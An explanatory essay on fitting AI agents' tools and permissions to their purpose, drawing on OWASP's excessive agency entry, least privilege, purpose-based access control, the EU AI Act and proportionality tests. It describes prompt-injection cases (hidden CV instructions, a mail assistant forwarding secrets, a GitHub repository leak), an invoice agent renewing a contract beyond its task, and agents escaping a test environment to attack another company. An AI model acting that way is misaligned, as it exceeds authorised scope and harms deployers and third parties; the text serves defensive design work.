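# Matching an AI agent's capabilities to its purpose: what counts as proportionate

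## What does it mean for an agent's capabilities not to fit its purpose?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses its own steps towards a goal. A tool is a function that the model can call to read or change something outside itself, for example to look up a record, send a message or delete a server. The organisation that deploys an agent decides which tools it gets and what those tools may read or change. An agent's capabilities don't fit its purpose when they are too limited for its job, or when they exceed what the job needs and so let the agent do more harm if it makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it.

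A tool that deletes cloud resources, such as servers, disks and databases, can fit one agent's purpose but not another's. An agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running and repairing outages, might use it when a faulty server keeps returning errors to customers, because deleting that server may let a healthy replacement take over the traffic. But if the agent is a human resources (HR) assistant on a company's public website, where job applicants ask about vacancies and interview dates, nothing an applicant might ask requires deleting a server.

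Because the function is identical in both deployments, a rule about the tool alone would either deny it to the SRE agent or allow it for the HR assistant. A rule about the purpose alone is also inadequate. Repairing outages can justify removing one faulty server, but not a right to delete the customer database and its backups. An HR purpose doesn't rule out all deletion either, because an applicant may want to withdraw an application and have the record erased. Proportionality therefore depends on how the capability relates to the purpose. A capability is proportionate when it serves the purpose, has no adequate safer substitute, and brings benefits that justify its remaining risk.

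### What an agent can bring about

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an agent that recommends products to customers. The agent might need permission to read the database table that lists the products. It does not need permission to read other tables, or to insert, update or delete records in any table.

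A reviewer has to check both an agent's tools and its permissions, because neither alone shows what the agent can do. A tool may contain a delete function but be unable to delete anything because its account has read-only access. It is easier to miss that an agent may be able to delete things without a dedicated delete tool. OWASP gives the example of an application that needs to write output to a file and does so with a tool that runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. That tool will also run delete commands. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, advises anyone worried about a deleted database to remove the delete action from the agent's tool list, but adds that an agent working through an engineer's browser or command line could still delete a production resource.

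The capability set is therefore what matters. It is everything the agent can bring about through its tools and permissions, including by combining them. Model ability is different: it is the skill of the underlying language model. Clinton reports a case where model ability changed but nobody altered the capability set. Anthropic had built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, post in the workplace chat service Slack and draft a document for the post-incident review. In November 2025, the company replaced the model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and left the tools, permissions and prompts unchanged. During an incident soon after, the agent found the root cause before any human had arrived. It then sent a Slack message to a second agent, which had access to the code, and asked for a fix. A human reviewed the resulting change before it went into production.

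Clinton calls this emergent behaviour and attributes it to the better model. But the agent's route to a code change was through Slack access it already had. The original review had judged the worst outcome to be some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel, which suggests how easily reviewers judge a set of capabilities by what the current model does with it. This is one company's account of its own product, and the episode ended well. Still, Clinton seems right that developers should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on a belief about what today's model cannot do.

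Autonomy is how much an agent can do before a person or an independent check must decide. Two email agents with the same tools can differ only in autonomy, with one sending its replies and the other leaving drafts for its owner. The wiki page *AWS Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* reproduces definitions from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that separate the range of actions a system can take from its independence in taking them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) combines the two in a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. The guide uses "blast radius" for the harm that remains possible once the security controls are in force.

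Much of that harm would come from outsiders. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An applicant could put white text on the white background of a CV, telling the HR assistant to delete a server. If the assistant did so, it would be a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use authority they don't have themselves. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, with permission to write into a system directory. A user told it to put its debugging output into a file in that directory that happened to hold the billing records. The compiler overwrote the file because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

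The two ideas overlap but are not the same. An agent can be a confused deputy without any hidden text. For example, an applicant could ask the HR assistant to delete something, and it could comply. OWASP's definition for agents, which Tech Jacks Solutions quotes, covers both cases because it describes an agent that has higher privileges than its user and cannot tell legitimate requests from injected ones.

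It is unclear how often this happens. Prompt injection heads OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, though the counts cannot confirm it. Either way, OWASP advises designers to assume that an injection will one day succeed and to restrict in advance what the model is allowed to do.

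### Three senses of "intent"

Discussions of whether an agent stayed within bounds often focus on its "intent", a word people use in different ways. It can mean the deployer's purpose in using the agent, the user's request, or the goal the agent infers and pursues, which may not match either of the other two.

*Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026), a Microsoft report, further divides the deployer's side into three layers. Developer intent is what the builders designed the agent to do, role-based intent is the job it has in a particular organisation, and organisational intent is the policy and regulation around that job. In one example, an HR onboarding assistant guides new employees, answers questions about company policy and schedules mandatory training. It can read general HR documents and training calendars, but data protection law keeps it from collecting personal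 data it does not need. If the layers conflict, organisational policy takes priority, followed by the role, the developer's design and, last, the user's request. An agent built to sort email should therefore not delete messages without explicit authorisation, even if the user tells it to.

This scheme has no separate place for the goal that the agent infers. Copty and colleagues treat inference mainly as reading the user correctly, as when "Weather now" means the local weather. *AI Intent Detection*, by the security company Zenity, instead reserves "agent intent" for the goal an agent is pursuing at a given moment, which its memory, context, role and tools all shape. The distinction matters because the user often supplies very little. Forrester's *Intent is the new epicenter of agentic security* describes a user who only hints at a goal and an agent that chooses how to reach it.

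OpenAI's guide gives a good example of an agent pursuing its task in a way nobody authorised. An agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount may be under the limit, but a renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and signing contracts was not the agent's task. The example involves no attacker or bad request. The agent inferred a goal that helps with its job, but in a way the organisation had not agreed to. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a far more serious case, in which agents that OpenAI had asked to solve test problems in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of the test environment and attacked another company's systems.

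"Intent-purpose mismatch" is a possible name for all of this, but it is not a settled term. OWASP's entry on excessive agency does not use it, and neither do Copty and colleagues, who write of "intent alignment". A similar phrase, "purpose mismatch", appears in a reader's comment on *Permission Is Not Purpose*, a blog post by Self-Correcting Systems (2026). The commenter, Mykola Kondratiuk, uses it for an agent that was given access to salaries for audits and then uses that access to answer an ad hoc question about hiring. Every permission check passes, but the use is still wrong. It is reasonable to name this problem, but an informal comment is not a definition, and "intent-purpose mismatch" doesn't specify whose intent it refers to.

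A misfit between capabilities and purpose also exists before anyone uses the agent, whereas a request that exceeds the purpose, or a goal that departs from it, arises while the agent is running. The public HR assistant with the delete tool has that misfit at launch, and would have it even if every applicant were honest and the model never made a mistake.

### Excessive agency

OWASP calls the resulting weakness excessive agency. This vulnerability lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. The trigger can be an invented fact or an attack. OWASP traces the vulnerability to three root causes, which may occur together.

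Excessive functionality means that an agent has access to functions it doesn't need for its intended operation. For instance, a developer who wants an agent to read documents might install a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means that the tool has more access to the systems behind it than the agent needs, as when a function for reading one user's files connects through an account that can open every user's files. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take high-impact actions without independent verification or approval, such as deleting documents without asking the user to confirm.

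One example in the entry shows all three. A personal assistant has access to someone's mailbox in order to summarise incoming messages. Reading is all it needs, but the plugin that the developer picked can also send. An attacker writes an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant, on reading it, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker. OWASP lists three ways to prevent this:

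- use a plugin that can only read mail, which removes the excess functionality;
- connect to the mail service with read-only rights, which removes the excess permissions;
- make the user review every draft and press "send", which removes the excess autonomy.

A cap on the number of messages per hour would reduce the damage without preventing it.

Any of the three measures would stop the automatic forwarding, but only two of them fix the mismatch between the assistant's capabilities and its purpose. A read-only plugin or a read-only connection leaves the assistant with what summarising requires. Manual review is only a precaution, because the assistant can still draft and send messages, which it should not be able to do if its purpose is to summarise. Safety then depends on the user noticing a strange draft.

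The entry judges whether functions and permissions are excessive by comparing them with "intended operation", so it already uses purpose as the standard. This works well for the HR assistant, which clearly doesn't need its delete tool. It helps less with the SRE agent, where deletion may be both necessary and dangerous. OWASP recommends requiring approval for high-impact actions, but the deployer still has to work out whether the power is worth granting.

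Security practitioners now see the problem as more pressing. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition of its list, Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, says that excessive agency is "now number three". It was sixth in 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, and the three causes are unchanged. Bargury adds that this is the risk on which expert judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly. He is not neutral, because his company sells protection for agents, but the new edition did weigh the experts' ranking against thousands of incidents.

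### From least privilege to least agency

OWASP's remedy for surplus functions and permissions is to cut them to the minimum necessary. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated this idea in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to leave fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege.

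The principle applies fairly clearly to conventional software, because developers fix the program's behaviour in advance. For example, a reporting program might only ever read from a database but connect through an account that can also delete records. The account breaks the principle, but the extra permission goes unused unless a bug or an intruder causes a deletion. An agent with the same account and a tool that accepts any database command could choose to delete records, because it picks its actions at run time from those available to it.

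OpenAI's guide uses the invoice example to compare an employee, conventional software and an agent. An employee who comes across the lapsing subscription recognises a new commitment and escalates it. Conventional software stops because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may attempt the payment. A deployer cannot remove this tendency without also removing the agent's ability to handle situations nobody wrote rules for, which is the reason for using one. AWS makes that argument against relying on prompts or alignment alone to restrain an agent, and concludes that fixed controls outside the agent should determine which tools, operations and data it can reach.

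"Least agency" extends least privilege to this situation. OWASP introduced the term in December 2025 with a separate list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The software security company Aikido, in its *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, describes the principle as granting agents only the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. Clinton recommends granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task". The two versions differ slightly. An agent that can delete only one kind of temporary server, and does so without asking, may satisfy Clinton's wording but fail OWASP's if the task could be done just as well with a person approving each deletion. Clinton's wording is the better guide to which capabilities an agent should have, as long as its autonomy is also considered separately.

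Both versions require that the agent can still do its task, so neither aims for the smallest possible agent. Microsoft runs a real counterpart of the SRE agent, the Azure SRE Agent, which has tools, an environment for executing code and access to production resources. The agent has narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for changes, but Microsoft reports after a year in production that restriction alone is not enough, because the same authority makes the agent both risky and useful. Whether its permissions are too narrow depends on what the agent is for. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends that teams document a purpose and a named owner for each agent, along with roles based on its tasks and limited to the resources it needs.

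## How precisely must an agent's purpose be stated?

Suppose a company records the purpose of its public HR assistant as "help with HR". HR departments hire, pay and discipline people and handle their departures, so a developer could argue for access to salaries, for a tool that sends email in the company's name, and even for the delete tool, because someone has to remove the virtual machines of former employees. These arguments are all honest, and the purpose is too broad for a reviewer to use it to reject any of them.

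A purpose is precise enough when a reviewer can tell from it whether a particular operation on a particular resource is part of the job. That takes more than a list of tasks. The statement also has to cover the objects the agent works on, the effects it may have on them, the exclusions, and the audience, meaning everyone who can give the agent instructions or write text that it will read. For the HR assistant, it might look like this:

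| Element | Public HR assistant |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Answer questions about vacancies, tell applicants their interview dates, handle withdrawn applications |
| Objects | Published job advertisements, the interview calendar, the signed-in applicant's own application |
| Permitted effects | Read the advertisements and that applicant's interview dates; erase that applicant's application at their request |
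| Exclusions | Employee records, other applicants' files, and any change to servers, accounts or whole databases |
| Audience | Anyone on the internet, including whoever wrote the CVs |

The salaries, the email tool and the server deletion now fall outside the purpose. The purpose still includes one kind of deletion, but only of a single record belonging to the person who asks.

### The invoice agent

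Exclusions are worth writing down even when the tasks are clear. In OpenAI's guide of August 2026, for example, an invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing subscription so that it can go on processing invoices. An ordinary payment control would check whether the company permits payments to this vendor, whether the amount is under the limit and whether the agent's credentials are valid. The renewal could pass all three checks. OpenAI judges the renewal by whether it is part of the task, not by whether the agent can reach the payment system.

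The example shows that permissions can allow an action that the task does not include. A check on vendor and amount doesn't distinguish between paying an invoice, which settles a debt the company already has, and renewing a subscription, which creates a new one. Because the example is hypothetical, it isn't evidence of how often agents take such actions.

Permissions could still capture the difference. The payment system could refuse any payment that lacks the number of an invoice a person has approved. This would let routine invoices through and block the renewal. But someone can write that rule only after describing the task as "pay approved invoices" rather than "keep supplier payments running".

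Even "pay approved invoices" may be too loose. Suppose the vendor sends an invoice for next year's subscription, and paying it renews the contract. The employee in OpenAI's comparison checks each invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record. The agent's purpose needs a similar condition that allows the agent to pay invoices that match an order the company has already placed, but not to make a payment that starts or extends a contract.

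OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and sending new commitments to an independent approver. One way to do this is with a task token, a digital credential that ties a piece of work to the agent's running software and to whoever started it. The token can record the permitted purpose and scope, and the software around the agent exchanges it for short-lived credentials that work only for a specific resource and action. This is useful, but a token that records the purpose as "invoice processing" still doesn't settle whether the renewal is within that purpose.

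### What AWS and Microsoft ask deployers to write down

A written role definition is the simplest control an agent can have and the one teams most often skip, according to AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria*. AWS wants a "job description" for each agent, with these fields:

- a name and identifier;
- the primary purpose;
- the stakeholders who depend on the agent;
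- its level of autonomy, on a scale that runs from observer through assistant, autonomous and orchestrator to innovator;
- success criteria with measurable targets;
- out-of-scope topics;
- escalation procedures.

In AWS's guidance, business and technical staff both sign the agent's statement of purpose, a named person owns it, and the team reviews it every quarter or when the business requirements change. AWS's reason is that the other controls depend on the statement. Without one, a team sets its guardrails and alarms according to what it assumes the agent will do.

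A deployer who filled in this template carefully would catch the invoice problem by listing new and renewed contracts as out of scope and naming the person who should receive them. But the template covers topics rather than operations or resources. AWS suggests enforcing the boundaries with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, which restricts topics and filters content, but a payment to a permitted vendor may not look like a forbidden topic. The stakeholder list also leaves out part of the audience, such as suppliers, who write the invoices the agent reads but may not be seen as depending on it.

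The success criteria must also be chosen carefully. AWS warns that a customer support agent with a target for response time but none for resolved cases is optimising for the wrong thing. Similarly, an invoice agent judged only on the share of invoices paid on time would score better if it renewed the subscription.

Microsoft asks for a shorter purpose statement, "what it is allowed to do and why", but more detail about access. It advises teams to build roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", and to limit each role by resource, by data and by operation (read, write, export or administer). These roles and limits specify the objects and effects that AWS's template leaves out.

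Microsoft also describes how a purpose can go out of date. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to need only reading. Later the agent is also expected to fix the problems it finds, and the team grants wide write access without rethinking the role. Microsoft recommends a new approval whenever the workflow changes materially. It also warns against relying on prompts, or on an assurance that "the agent will only do X", in place of hard limits on access. A purpose statement likewise doesn't limit an agent's access until someone turns it into permissions.

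### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for it, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider specifies in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from how people can be expected to behave or from the system's interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Amendments in 2026 changed the definition of a safety component, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* still has the same definition of intended purpose.

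Under these definitions, the purpose is a matter of record, and the record includes advertising. A provider that sells an assistant for "all your HR needs" therefore can't easily point to a narrow manual to claim a narrower purpose. The purpose also includes context, so on a natural reading, answering applicants on a public website and answering HR staff on an internal one are different purposes, even if the software is the same.

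Neither definition mentions tools or permissions, or includes a test of whether a system has more of them than its purpose requires. Under the Act, the provider states the purpose, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, often chooses the tools. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. If a company buys a general assistant and connects it to the company's cloud account, the provider's documents may not mention deleting servers. If the company builds the agent itself and puts it into service under its own name, it is also the provider, so the same organisation states the purpose and chooses the tools.

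The idea of foreseeable misuse is helpful for the HR assistant because it means considering what applicants might do as well as what they should do. A hidden instruction in a CV plausibly counts. The invoice agent is a less clear case. Nobody used it for the wrong purpose, but it went beyond its task while trying to complete it, and it is debatable whether that is "misuse" through interaction with another system.

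### Purposes attached to data

Long before anyone deployed agents like these, privacy researchers had to state purposes precisely enough for a computer to check. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li, 2008) attaches permitted purposes to data and arranges those purposes in a tree. "General purpose" is at the top, with administration, purchasing, shipping and marketing below it, and marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing.

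Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited purposes, P. The purposes that the data may actually serve are

permitted = (A and everything below it) − (P and everything above or below it).

The system allows a request only if its stated purpose is in the permitted set. Suppose a customer allows every use of her address except third-party marketing. Requests for shipping and direct marketing succeed, but a request for "marketing" fails because third-party marketing is below it in the tree of purposes. This is a good feature because it prevents a request from gaining access for a prohibited purpose by stating a broader one. "Help with HR" would fail in the same way if the company had prohibited any purpose below it.

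Finding out the purpose of a request is difficult. Byun and Li consider inferring it from context, but this is hard to do accurately and efficiently. They also consider registering one purpose for each application, but this does not work for complex applications that use data for several purposes. They choose to have users state the purpose with each query. Relying on this alone would require complete trust in the users, so their system also checks whether the user's role may claim that purpose. For example, it might let marketing staff claim "service update" only if sending such updates is their job, and only between 9 am and 5 pm.

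For the invoice agent, the company could label its payment details with "pay approved invoices" as an allowed purpose and "enter into contracts" as a prohibited one. If the agent gave "new contract" as its purpose, the system would refuse access. But the agent inferred that the renewal supports invoice processing, so it would probably give invoice processing as its purpose, which its role allows, and the check would pass. Tschantz, Datta and Wing make the same criticism in general terms in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), where they note that a user can perform actions that do not fit the purposes of their role. Byun and Li designed the scheme to protect personal data, which it does better than it would control contracts.

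The stated purpose is only a label, with no defined meaning. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) calls this one of the most serious problems in the field and adds that a system should also check whether the stated purpose can be achieved.

### Actions chosen while planning

Tschantz and colleagues try to supply the missing meaning. On their account, an action is for a purpose if the actor chooses it while planning to achieve that purpose. They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices whose results are uncertain. In each state q, the actor chooses an action a and receives a reward r(q, a), which measures how far the action serves the purpose. The value of a plan is

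V(q) = r(q, a) + γ × (the expected value of the next state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. An auditor works out the best plans for the permitted purpose and compares them with the log of what the person did. If none of those plans could have produced the log, the person was not acting only for that purpose.

The best plans must also contain no redundant steps. An action is redundant if the rest of the plan would achieve the goal without it. This condition is weaker than requiring every action to be necessary. If a doctor must consult one of two equally good specialists, neither consultation is necessary, because the doctor could choose the other, but the one that takes place still serves the diagnosis.

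The main example from Tschantz and colleagues is a doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice. The X-ray alone gives a diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise he has to send it, and the practice's test then succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step it takes. If the X-ray was already clear, sending it delays the diagnosis by one step and lowers its value from 10.8 to 9.72. No best plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray, so the auditor can conclude that the doctor broke the rule. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it is part of the best plan for treatment and also of the best plan for profit. The auditor can't tell from the log which purpose the doctor had in mind, so he has what the paper calls "tenable deniability".

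This account easily rules out the HR assistant's delete tool, because deleting a server does not improve any plan for answering applicants. The invoice agent is a harder case. Suppose its purpose is to pay approved invoices, with a reward for each one paid. If processing depends on the signing service, the agent will pay fewer invoices without the renewal, so the renewal is not redundant and counts as being for the purpose. Discounting later rewards makes the problem worse. Asking a person to renew the subscription adds a step and delays every later reward, so the best plan may well be to renew without asking.

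I don't think this is a flaw in the theory. The theory explains what an action is for, and the agent does attempt the renewal in order to process invoices. But an action can serve a purpose without being authorised.

 

The company has to supply the missing condition by removing "enter into a contract" from the agent's available actions, because a better description of the goal would not be enough. Tschantz and colleagues make a similar point with a traveller who flies to Washington for a lecture but would have driven if he did not also have a business meeting in New York. Combining the two purposes gives odd answers about which purpose each flight serves. They find it more natural to say that the Washington flight is for the lecture, under the constraint that he must not miss the meeting.

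They also doubt that organisations can enforce purposes directly. A purpose may work better as a guide for writing operational rules. For example, a hospital that forbids doctors to refer patients to their own practices never has to judge a doctor's motives. The rule that every payment must match an existing order likewise removes the need to judge why the invoice agent made a payment.

### Permissions tied to declared intent

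Some security companies and researchers want an agent's purpose to play a more direct part in controlling its access. In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat proposes that a permission should become active only when the agent's declared intent and circumstances match what the organisation approved in advance. Without a record of intent, an agent that calls a cloud service only to observe may get the same broad access as one that calls it to make changes. He also argues that people can't meaningfully review thousands of low-level permissions, but can judge whether an agent should be doing a certain class of work. Apelblat is chief executive of Token Security, a vendor in this market, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

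There is some experimental evidence that a written purpose adds information that a list of tools and settings does not contain. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes an "Intent Profile", which combines the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. The paper tests the profile on more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. It measures how well a detector separates bad runs from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.949 with the profile and 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration, while AlignmentCheck, an existing detector, scored 0.909. But the detector examined runs after they had finished, so it could not have stopped an invoice agent from renewing the subscription.

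The main objection is that a declared intent can be wrong. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, notes that even a well-intentioned agent may misunderstand what its user wants. An attacker can also cause the error. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) points out that user requests, documents and tool results enter the same planning process with equal influence. A supplier could write on an invoice that renewing the subscription is a required step in processing it. The agent might then declare "invoice processing" as its intent, which would activate the permission. Byun and Li's self-stated purposes have the same weakness, but here an outsider can also influence what the agent declares.

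The objection is strong against intent that the agent declares while it works, but much weaker against a purpose that the deployer wrote beforehand and the agent cannot change. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between expressed intent, the user's request as it appears in trusted input, and inferred intent, a program's interpretation of that request. Zheng and colleagues let an inferred task narrow the user's existing authority but never widen it. With that restriction, a mistaken declaration may still lead to a bad action within the agent's existing authority, but it can't give the agent the power to sign contracts.

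*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues, however, that users cannot specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals emerge during the work. Even "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" may be unsafe, depending on how the user's project is organised. A purpose statement therefore also needs an instruction for cases it does not cover. OpenAI advises that when a legitimate task outgrows its original scope, the agent should pause until someone with the authority to extend the scope decides whether to do so.

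## When is a capability proportionate to a purpose?

Suppose the company with the public HR assistant wants it to tell applicants why they were rejected. The reasons are in the interviewers' notes, so the assistant needs permission to read them. A reviewer applying least privilege would narrow that permission as far as the job allows, perhaps to read-only access to the notes about the signed-in applicant, and then grant it.

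Even if the assistant needs the notes, that doesn't mean the company should let it read them. Interviewers wrote the notes for colleagues and may have included blunt remarks or comparisons with other candidates. Anyone on the internet can apply for a job and then try to get the assistant to repeat what they wrote. Least privilege covers only whether the agent needs a permission. To judge proportionality, the reviewer must also decide whether the need justifies the risk.

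### The legal test

Lawmakers and courts face a similar problem when a public measure limits people's rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises EU lawmakers on measures that affect privacy. The EDPS's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019) describe a test with three steps:

- suitability: the measure can achieve its objective;
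- necessity: no less intrusive measure would achieve the objective as well;
- balance: the disadvantages of the measure do not outweigh its advantages.

The EDPS calls necessity a "pre-condition for proportionality", so if a measure fails the necessity test, there is no need to weigh its advantages. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned this way in 2014 about a law that made companies retain communications data. It concluded that the law was disproportionate because it went beyond what was strictly necessary.

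The same steps apply to the HR assistant's possible permissions. The tool for deleting servers fails on suitability. Permission to read every applicant's interview notes fails on necessity, because access to the signed-in applicant's notes would work just as well. Permission to read only those notes passes both. The company then has to weigh the value of the feedback against the chance that the assistant reveals something harmful.

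British courts first ask an extra question, which is whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a right at all. The UK Supreme Court restated it in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions against Russia. The question is worth asking about agents too, because an agent's capabilities can fit a bad purpose perfectly. If a company deploys an agent to search employees' private messages for signs of disloyalty, the agent does need access to the messages, but the purpose itself is wrong and adjusting the permissions won't fix it.

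The judgment also quotes an earlier ruling that the questions are "logically separate" but overlap in practice, because the same facts bear on more than one of them. They overlap for agents too, since a safer substitute is seldom quite as good as the original. For example, HR staff could write a short feedback statement for each rejected applicant, and the assistant could read that instead of the notes. Whether the statement is an adequate substitute depends on how much work it takes and how much risk it removes, and both facts also matter for the balance.

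The legal test is only an analogy. The EDPS wrote for lawmakers whose measures limit fundamental rights, whereas a company that lets an agent delete one of its own test servers usually limits nobody's rights. The order of the questions still applies, and following it keeps a reviewer from using the importance of the agent's work to justify a useless or needlessly broad permission.

### Coverage and excess authority

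Two quantities help with the first two steps. Coverage is the share of the tasks within an agent's purpose that its capability set can complete:

coverage = tasks the agent can complete ÷ all tasks within its purpose.

Excess authority is any permission the agent holds beyond a minimal sufficient set. A set of permissions is sufficient if the agent can complete the intended tasks with it, and minimal if removing any one permission would make at least one of those tasks impossible.

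A purpose may have several minimal sufficient sets of permissions. An agent that has to find out why a program fails to build could read the log of the last attempt or run the build again. Either permission is enough, but only running the build executes code. The reviewer should measure the excess against the set that could do the least harm.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe a coding assistant that can do far more than its task requires. The user connects it to GitHub, where developers store code in projects called repositories, using a classic personal access token, which carries broad rights over the user's repositories. This gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and all of them work in any repository that is open to the user. The user asks for a summary of the open issues, or reported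 problems, in one repository, a task that needs two read-only tools on that repository.

About 38 of the 40 tools are therefore excess. This understates the excess, because the two useful tools also work in every other repository. If the user has 50 repositories, as in a later example in the paper, the summary needs only two of up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository.

Researchers have reported an attack that uses this kind of excess. A malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token with read access to a single repository would have prevented it. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, for which the assistant has to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository. The choice of token affects both quantities:

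| Access | Coverage of the three tasks | Excess while summarising issues |
|---|---|---|
| Two read-only tools on one repository | 1 of 3 | None |
| The same, plus reading and writing that repository's code | 2 of 3 | Access to the code |
| Classic token | 3 of 3 | About 38 tools, and every other repository |

Full coverage does not by itself justify the classic token, because a token limited to the two repositories involved would also cover all three tasks if the user knew in advance which repositories those were. Full coverage is also not always the right aim, because the last few tasks may require far more authority than all the others together.

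Excess authority is common in ordinary computing. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions. Some of the other 99% may still have been necessary, because an account may need a permission only once a year. Frequent use doesn't prove that authority is proportionate either. Parkinson and colleagues note that it shows the agent needs the authority for its work, but not that the agent can safely hold it permanently.

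Agents may also use capabilities they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases. The rate in real deployments may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will leave an unnecessary tool unused.

A deployer should remove excess authority before weighing anything. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) supports this by arguing that an agent cannot misuse a credential it was never issued, however well it reasons or evades controls. The protection should last as models improve, provided the agent has no other route to the same effect.

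### Weighing useful and wrongful uses

With the excess gone, the remaining capabilities are useful but may still be dangerous. The balance between the two can be written as

n·v ≥ k·m·L.

Here n is the number of times the agent will use the capability well in some period, such as a month, and v is the average value of each of those uses. Similarly, m is the expected number of wrongful uses in the same period, and L is the average loss from each. The caution factor k is at least 1, and a higher k means that the benefits must exceed the expected losses by a wider margin. The inequality is an illustration made for this discussion and not a published standard.

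A use can be wrongful even when there is no attacker. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the security question is whether the right person or organisation authorised this particular action, within the intended scope and in the current context. By this standard, m includes successful prompt injections, plain mistakes, and cases like the invoice agent's attempt to renew a subscription.

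Both sides of the inequality should be measured against the next narrower option, the best available arrangement that gives the agent less power. So v is the extra value over that option, and m·L is the extra expected loss.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 rejected applicants ask for feedback each month. If the assistant can't read the interview notes, a member of staff has to reply, at an extra cost of £5 per request. The benefit of access, n·v, is then £1,000 a month. The company expects the assistant to reveal something damaging once every 50 months, at a cost of £20,000, so m is 0.02 and m·L is £400 a month. Access passes the test if k is 1 but fails if k is 3, because 3 × £400 is £1,200, which is more than the benefit.

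Suppose staff could write the short feedback statements for £1 each. Compared with this option, letting the assistant read the full notes saves only £200 a month but still adds nearly all of the £400 risk, so full access fails the test even with k at 1. A reviewer who compared full access only with having staff answer every request would have approved it, even though the savings don't justify the extra risk.

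The inequality also explains why excess authority should be removed first. If a permission has no useful uses, n is zero, and any risk is enough for it to fail. The principle of least privilege covers these cases. Benefits and risks need to be weighed only when a permission has both.

### Where the caution factor comes from

British safety regulation contains a precedent for k. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, has published how its inspectors interpret this. According to its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its costs are "grossly disproportionate" to its benefits. An employer may decline a measure only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor", which starts at 1 and rises with the risk.

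Withholding a capability from an agent can be treated as a safety measure of this kind. The cost is the useful work the company gives up, n·v, and the benefit is the harm avoided, m·L. Under HSE's rule, the company should withhold the capability unless (n·v) ÷ (m·L) is greater than the disproportion factor, k. This is another form of the inequality above.

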